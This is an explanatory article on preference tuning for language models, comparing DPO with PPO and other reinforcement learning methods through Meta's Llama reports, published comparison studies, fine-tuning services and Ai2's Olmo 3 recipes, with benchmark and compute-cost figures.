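In the introduction to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta describes its combination of SFT, rejection sampling and DPO as a relatively simple procedure, and writes that more complex reinforcement learning algorithms "tend to be less stable and harder to scale". The same preference for simplicity led Meta to build Llama 3 as a standard dense model rather than a mixture-of-experts model.

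Meta reported that it had explored on-policy algorithms such as PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following benchmarks such as IFEval.

The claim that DPO needs less compute is easy to believe at this scale. Storing the weights would take 1.6 terabytes for DPO, which uses two copies of the 405B model, and 3.2 terabytes for PPO with four models of that size.

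The claim about quality is harder to assess because Meta gives no benchmark scores or GPU-hours with it and does not describe the PPO runs. Readers cannot tell how large DPO's advantage was or how carefully Meta had tuned PPO. Inexperience with PPO is an unlikely explanation for the advantage, because Meta had already used PPO for Llama 2 and listed it for the April release. But Meta ran DPO with fresh human preferences in every round and a modified loss, so its finding is weak support for running DPO once on a public dataset.

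### Which later models used DPO?

The table shows what developers disclosed about their main post-training stages. The entries for 2026 follow Lambert and Timbers.

| Model and developer | Date of disclosure | Place of DPO | Other main stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral Instruct, Mistral AI | Dec 2023 | After SFT | SFT |
| Llama 3, Meta | Apr 2024 | Order not disclosed | SFT, rejection sampling, PPO |
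| Llama 3.1, Meta | Jul 2024 | After SFT in each of six rounds | Rejection sampling, SFT |
| Qwen2.5, Alibaba | Dec 2024 | Between SFT and online RL | SFT, GRPO |
| Llama 4, Meta | Apr 2025 | After online RL | Light SFT, online RL |
| Qwen3, Alibaba | May 2025 | None | SFT and RL in four stages |
| Kimi K2.5, Moonshot AI | Jan 2026 | None listed | SFT, RL on text and images |
| MiMo Flash v2, Xiaomi | Jan 2026 | None listed | SFT, distillation from specialists |
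| GLM-5, Z.ai | Feb 2026 | None listed | SFT, three stages of RL |
| DeepSeek V4, DeepSeek | Apr 2026 | None listed | Distillation from specialists |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia | Jun 2026 | None listed | SFT, distillation from specialists |
| MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft | Jun 2026 | None listed | Specialist RL, SFT, final RL |

**Qwen2.5.** In *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba's Qwen team describes using DPO mainly for math, coding, logic and instruction following, where an answer can be right or wrong but may be hard for a reward model to evaluate. The SFT model wrote several answers to each new question. The team then ran code or compared results with known answers, and used the answers that passed as chosen and those that failed as rejected. People and automated systems also reviewed the data. The team trained on the resulting 150,000 or so pairs for one epoch with a learning rate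 of 7e-7.

The team calls this stage "offline reinforcement learning", whereas Meta had presented DPO as an alternative to reinforcement learning. It says the advantage was that it could prepare the training signal in advance. It left qualities such as helpfulness, concision and harmlessness to a later online stage with a reward model and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, eight in this case, and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so it doesn't need PPO's value model.

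**Qwen3.** Five months later, the Qwen team had dropped DPO. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the team first trained its largest models in long step-by-step reasoning through SFT, then used GRPO to train them on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. This replaced DPO for math and code. After another SFT stage, the team ran reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of tasks. It still used human preference data, but only to train one of the reward models for this last stage.

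The Qwen team skipped most of this process for the smaller Qwen3 models and distilled them from the larger ones. It first trained them on the larger models' answers, then had them generate their own answers and trained them to bring their token probabilities closer to a larger model's. The team reports better results than with the four-stage process, using a tenth of the GPU-hours. It gives no explicit reason for abandoning DPO, but its new methods trained on answers the model generated during training, which an offline set of pairs cannot provide.

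**Llama 4.** Meta explained why it changed course. Its April 2025 announcement, quoted in *Llama 4*, describes light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. Online reinforcement learning was central to this recipe, though less than a year earlier Meta had called such algorithms harder to scale.

Meta ran DPO last so that it would not restrict exploration during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce good answers that the model produces, so it needs some variety in what the model tries. In a passage reproduced in timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), Meta writes that SFT and DPO "can over-constrain the model" and reduce accuracy, particularly in reasoning, coding and math. It therefore also removed more than half of its SFT data, which Llama models had classified as too easy. Meta criticized SFT as much as DPO, and the passage includes no measurements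 that separate their effects.

None of the six 2026 recipes that Lambert and Timbers outline has a DPO stage. Among the recipes they list from after Llama 4, only Ai2's Olmo 3 has one. DeepSeek had no DPO stage to drop, since Lambert and Timbers describe its V3 model of December 2024 as trained with SFT and GRPO.

Three of the six models used multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The developers train separate specialists in areas such as math and coding, using SFT and then reinforcement learning. A general model then writes its own answers, and for each token, training moves its probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. Lambert and Timbers attribute the method's popularity partly to conflicts between skills, which DPO does not specifically address. They say that training on math, code and agent tasks in a single reinforcement learning run eventually improves one at the expense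 of another.

These outlines show that DPO is no longer a main stage, but labs may still use it in smaller ways that the outlines omit. For example, Lambert and Timbers note that MiMo's specialist models went through older-style post-training recipes, but they don't list every step.

### DPO as a service for customers

OpenAI also let customers apply DPO to its models using their own preference pairs, as one of four fine-tuning methods on its platform. OpenAI's guide recommends DPO for tasks such as summarizing with the right focus or writing chat messages in the right tone, and advises running SFT on the preferred answers first. Customers could set β anywhere from 0 to 2 or let the platform choose. The service handled only text, and each example could contain only one turn of conversation. OpenAI tested the resulting models in 13 safety categories and blocked those that failed too often.

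Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, added DPO for the whole GPT-4.1 family in mid-2025 (AliciaFrame, 2025, *June Fine-Tuning Updates*). According to its documentation, Microsoft offers DPO because many customers struggle to write enough example answers for SFT but already have preference data from user logs or from A/B tests, in which different users see different versions of a product. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) published a new guide to running DPO on its platform.

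OpenAI is closing its whole self-serve fine-tuning platform, including SFT, so the closure is little evidence about DPO in particular. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed fine-tuning to new organizations on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 shut down on 14 January 2027, so customers who train one just before the deadline will have about a week to use it.

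The service also did not show that OpenAI had trained GPT-4.1 with DPO. DPO suits customers well because they start with a finished model and usually want to adjust its style using data they already have. A lab building a new model can sample fresh answers at scale and employ specialists to run reinforcement learning. Closed labs seldom disclose which algorithms they use for this. Lambert and Timbers describe the closed recipes of 2024 only as having many stages of RLHF, which could mean either PPO or DPO.

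## Do the claims about cost, stability and quality hold up?

The cost claim holds up well. In Ai2's tests, a DPO run used about one-fourteenth as much machine time as a PPO run. The stability claim is partly right. PPO is easier to get badly wrong, but DPO's results also depend heavily on settings and data. The quality claim is the weakest. PPO generally produced better models in the two main controlled comparisons, both from 2024, although the difference was small on general preference data.

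### The 2024 comparisons

In June 2024, the Tülu team compared DPO with PPO in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024), a comparison it had left open in the Tülu 2 paper. The team started from the 13B Tülu 2 model after SFT. For each of five preference datasets, it trained one model with DPO and one with PPO, using a reward model trained on the same pairs for PPO. It cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs and tested the models on 11 benchmarks in six categories. The starting SFT model averaged 56.8.

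| Dataset | Source of preferences | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | Web votes | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | People | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | AI | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points, a statistically significant but small difference. The average is small partly because larger differences cancel out. PPO was 2.9 points better at coding and 1.3 points better at reasoning, but 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead on safety comes entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, which lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. The coding lead is more dependable because it appeared on every dataset.

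The team also trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback and got scores of 64.1 with DPO and 64.9 with PPO. One sentence in the paper says DPO scored higher on this test, but the results table shows the reverse.

Two months earlier, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, had reported larger gaps. They trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. With GPT-4 as the judge, the PPO model's answer won 42 percent of comparisons, the DPO model's won 30 percent, and the rest were ties.

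The gap between PPO and DPO was widest on competitive programming. In the CodeContests benchmark, a model writes 1,000 programs for each problem and submits ten of them to be run on hidden tests. Code Llama 34B solved 15.2 percent of the problems after SFT and 22.4 percent after PPO. After DPO it solved none, and much of its output was meaningless code.

A score of zero looks more like a failed training run than a measure of what DPO can do. PPO also had a better training signal, because its reward came from running the model's own programs against test cases, while DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs that came with the dataset. And PPO did not help every model. On APPS, another set of programming problems, the 7B Code Llama solved 30.0 percent of the introductory problems after SFT and 29.4 percent after PPO.

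### Separating the algorithm from the data

Choosing a good dataset mattered much more than choosing PPO over DPO. When Ivison and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on 14 datasets, its average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Some of that 9.5-point spread reflects dataset size, which varied from about 7,000 to 500,000 pairs. But even a small change to the labels could matter as much as the algorithm. Ranking UltraFeedback's answers by the average of GPT-4's separate ratings, instead of by its overall score, raised the DPO result by 0.7 points, the same as PPO's average lead over DPO.

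PPO also benefits from training on answers the model has just written. To see how much this helps, Xu and colleagues tested an iterative form of DPO. In each round, the model writes new answers, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The updated model then becomes the reference for the next round.

On HH-RLHF, a reward model that was not used in training scored ordinary DPO at 0.611, iterative DPO at 0.678 and PPO at 0.718. Using fresh answers with new labels thus closed a little over 60 percent of the gap between ordinary DPO and PPO. The rest could come from the algorithm or from details such as how often each method collected new answers.

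DPO can do badly when the preference pairs look unlike the model's own answers, as in a safety experiment with Llama 2 7B. After SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, DPO on a separate safety preference dataset produced safe answers only 55.4 percent of the time. Adding SFT on the safety dataset's safe answers raised this to 71.8 percent, and four rounds of iterative DPO reached 99.9 percent. PPO reached 99.5 percent without the extra SFT, and its answers were also much more helpful.

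Xu and colleagues illustrate the weakness using a model with only three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two answers 50 percent of the time each and never gives the third. The dataset contains one pair, in which the first answer beats the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once the second answer has zero probability, even if the model gives the third answer 90 percent of the time. PPO's objective prevents this because its KL penalty applies to every answer the model might give.

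Later work mostly agrees that DPO depends more on its data than PPO does. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) cites studies in which poor labels and mismatched answers hurt DPO more than PPO. It recommends some on-policy data as a remedy, but warns that relying too heavily on such data can destabilize training.

### Why Meta found the opposite

Meta found that DPO beat PPO for Llama 3, especially on instruction following. This could be consistent with the 2024 studies, because Meta used fresh preference pairs in every round, which would remove much of PPO's advantage. The SFT term in Meta's loss may also have helped.

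The results also depend on the choice of tests. In the comparison by Ivison and colleagues, PPO's average lead on instruction following was only 0.1 points, and DPO led on two of the five datasets. PPO's clearest advantage was in coding, which made up only 7 percent of Meta's comparisons. With a 405B model, each PPO experiment is also so expensive that a team may never find the best settings. Without details of Meta's PPO runs, nobody outside the company can check which of these explanations is right.

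Newer comparisons have not produced a clear winner. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), which tested three small models, PPO's average score was 0.24 points above DPO's on SmolLM-3B, 0.22 below on Llama-3.2-3B and 0.02 below on the third. Neither method moved any model more than 0.14 points from its starting score, so there was hardly any improvement to compare.

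*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for the mixed results: DPO should do well when the preference pairs cover a wide range of answers, and PPO when the model has to explore beyond them. In support, it cites Ivison and colleagues as finding that DPO can match PPO when the data is good, but their results don't show this. PPO's lead on UltraFeedback, their best dataset, was as large as on any other.

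### Is DPO more stable?

PPO can make a model much worse. Xu and colleagues started with a basic PPO setup and improved it one step at a time, measuring the share of introductory APPS problems that Code Llama 34B solved.

| Training | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6 |
| Basic PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0 |
| With advantage normalization | 38.1 |
| With larger batches as well | 42.3 |
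| With a gradually updated reference model as well | 44.4 |

The basic PPO setup more than halved the model's score on code. Adding advantage normalization, which rescales the training signal so that unusually high or low rewards do not dominate an update, only brought the score back to roughly its starting level. A team that stopped at either point would have concluded that PPO does not work on code.

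Settings that work for one model can also fail on another. Ivison and colleagues added more math and coding prompts to PPO training with a 70B reward model. The average score fell by 0.4 points for Tülu 2 13B. For Llama 3 8B, it fell from 65.8 to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3, and the reasoning score dropped by 20 points.

DPO has fewer parts that can fail, but it needs tuning as well. For Tülu 3, released in November 2024, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, tested a length-normalized version. It divides each log ratio by the number of tokens in the answer, so that a long answer does not count for more simply because it has more tokens. The scaled margin becomes

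$$\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

A sensible β is much larger with length normalization. In the earlier example, the log ratios differed by 7, so a β of 0.1 gave a margin of 0.7. If both answers were 100 tokens long, length-normalized DPO would need a β of 10 to produce the same margin. A developer who kept the usual 0.1 would get a margin of 0.007.

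Length-normalized DPO scored from 46.8 to 57.3 in the Tülu 3 tests, depending on the settings. That 10.5-point range is much wider than any gap between DPO and PPO in the Tülu team's earlier study, although the two studies used different benchmarks. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes DPO as more stable to train than PPO, but prone to favoring long answers and overfitting noisy data. DPO is stable in the sense that a run usually finishes without trouble, but that does not guarantee a good model.

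### How much does DPO save?

Lambert and colleagues also trained one model with PPO, which took about 28 hours on two multi-GPU servers, and another with DPO, which took about four hours on one. PPO therefore used about 14 times as many server-hours. The two models scored about the same, but the team had not tuned the reward model, so PPO might have done better with more work.

Few other measurements exist. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* puts PPO's training cost at four to eight times that of DPO, but doesn't show where the figure comes from. Ivison and colleagues acknowledge that PPO costs significantly more, but don't measure the difference. Their best PPO result also used a 70B reward model to train a 13B policy. The larger reward model raised the average score by only 0.6 points over a 13B one, mostly because school math scores improved.

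DPO does not save the cost of making preference data, because PPO needs the same pairs to train its reward model. DPO can even add to that cost. The Tülu 3 team made pairs by comparing its own SFT model's answers with those of other models, so a new SFT model would need new answers and judgments to keep the data on-policy. With PPO, a team can keep an existing reward model and use it to score the new policy's answers during training.

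The main benefit of DPO's lower compute use is that a team can run more experiments. With the compute needed for one PPO run, the Tülu 3 team could run DPO 14 times with different settings or datasets. Those choices can shift the result by several points, and PPO's average lead was 0.7 points, so a team with a limited budget would probably get a better model by tuning DPO.

### Using DPO before reinforcement learning

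Ai2 trained Tülu 3 with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and gives a reward only if it is correct. Ai2 kept this order for Olmo 3, which it described in December 2025. Olmo 3 includes Think models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models, which answer directly.

For Tülu 3, Ai2 had gathered answers from many models and had another model judge them. Few open models showed their reasoning, so Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, used a simpler method for the Think models. For each of 200,000 prompts, they took the chosen answer from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, which is about one-fiftieth the size, without judging the individual pairs. They cite Hugging Face's SmolLM3 as a precedent for pairing models of different ability, and as one of the few reasoning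 models trained with preference tuning.

The idea behind this method, called delta learning, is that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even when imitating the better one no longer helps. Ettinger and colleagues tested this on a 7B model that averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks after SFT. More SFT on the chosen answers lowered all ten scores and brought the average down to 64.5. DPO on the same chosen answers, paired with the weak ones, raised the average to 72.9.

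The chosen answers came from Qwen3 32B, a much stronger model that averaged 83.2. The Olmo team suspects these answers were still worse than the examples already in its SFT data. Zephyr's developers had seen the same pattern with UltraFeedback's best answers.

The Olmo team also found that making the rejected answers worse helps. In a test for the 7B Instruct model, the team's updated version of the UltraFeedback method averaged 55.4. Including answers from weaker models raised the average to 56.3, and always rejecting the lowest-scoring answer raised it to 57.4. Adding pairs from the two Qwen models raised it to 60.4. These results support Meta's preference for clear contrasts over the Zephyr team's choice of a random rejected answer, at least when most of the available answers are good.

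Ettinger and colleagues compared four versions of the 7B Think model to find out whether DPO is still useful when RLVR follows it. AIME is a US mathematics competition for high school students.

| Training | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 77.9 |
| SFT + DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.9 |
| SFT + RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 82.8 |
| SFT + DPO + RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 82.3 |

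DPO alone added 2.6 points and RLVR alone added 1.8. Together they added 4.0, nearly the sum of the two gains. But these are single runs, and differences of one or two points could be noise. The RLVR stage also lasted only 1,000 steps. When Ai2 extended the 32B Think model's training from 750 to 2,300 steps, the model was still improving when training stopped, so a longer RLVR stage might make up for skipping DPO.

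DPO slightly lowered the IFEval score, and RLVR then raised it above its level before DPO. The choice of teachers may explain the drop. Of the ten tests, the two Qwen models scored closest together on IFEval, at 87.4 and 62.3, so their answers provided the weakest training signal for DPO there. On AIME 2024, by comparison, they scored 80.3 and 11.2.

Meta ran DPO last in Llama 4 on the grounds that DPO can restrict exploration during reinforcement learning. The Olmo model's answers did become less varied after DPO. But with up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem, the DPO model solved more problems than the SFT model did, which made it a better starting point for RLVR. Meta's concern may still apply to its own models, which were much larger and trained on different data.

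### What each stage adds, and what it costs

The 32B Instruct model in the Olmo 3.1 update shows how unevenly the stages contribute.

| Test | SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFEval | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
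| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

On AIME 2025, reinforcement learning added 34.6 points, more than twice DPO's 15.1. DPO added more than reinforcement learning in programming. It also raised chat scores, and reinforcement learning then reversed part of that gain. Because reinforcement learning started from the DPO model, the table does not show what it would have achieved without DPO.

The difference in cost was much larger. For the 32B Think model, testing several learning rates for DPO took about 18 hours in total, with each job using 64 GPUs, so one run used at most about 1,150 GPU-hours. The first reinforcement learning run took about five days, including at least a day lost to technical problems. Ai2 later continued it for 21 days on 224 GPUs, which used about 113,000 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rate Ettinger and colleagues use, a DPO run cost at most about $2,300 and the reinforcement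 learning extension cost about $226,000.

Almost all of the extra cost comes from generating answers. The Think models' answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens during reinforcement learning. In a typical run, each step took about 1,000 seconds, of which 125 went to updating the model. For the 32B model, Ai2 used 20 nodes to generate answers and eight to train on them, and the training nodes were idle 75 percent of the time.

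Better engineering let Ai2 repeat the 7B run in six days instead of 15. Ai2 more than tripled its generation speed, partly by starting a new answer as soon as another finished and by updating the model without stopping generation.

The 18 hours for DPO don't include generating 400,000 answers, many with long reasoning, with the two Qwen models. Ai2 tested its mix of prompts on short answers first because experiments with long ones took much more compute. But Ai2 could reuse the same pairs of answers for every DPO run, whereas each reinforcement learning run had to generate its own answers.
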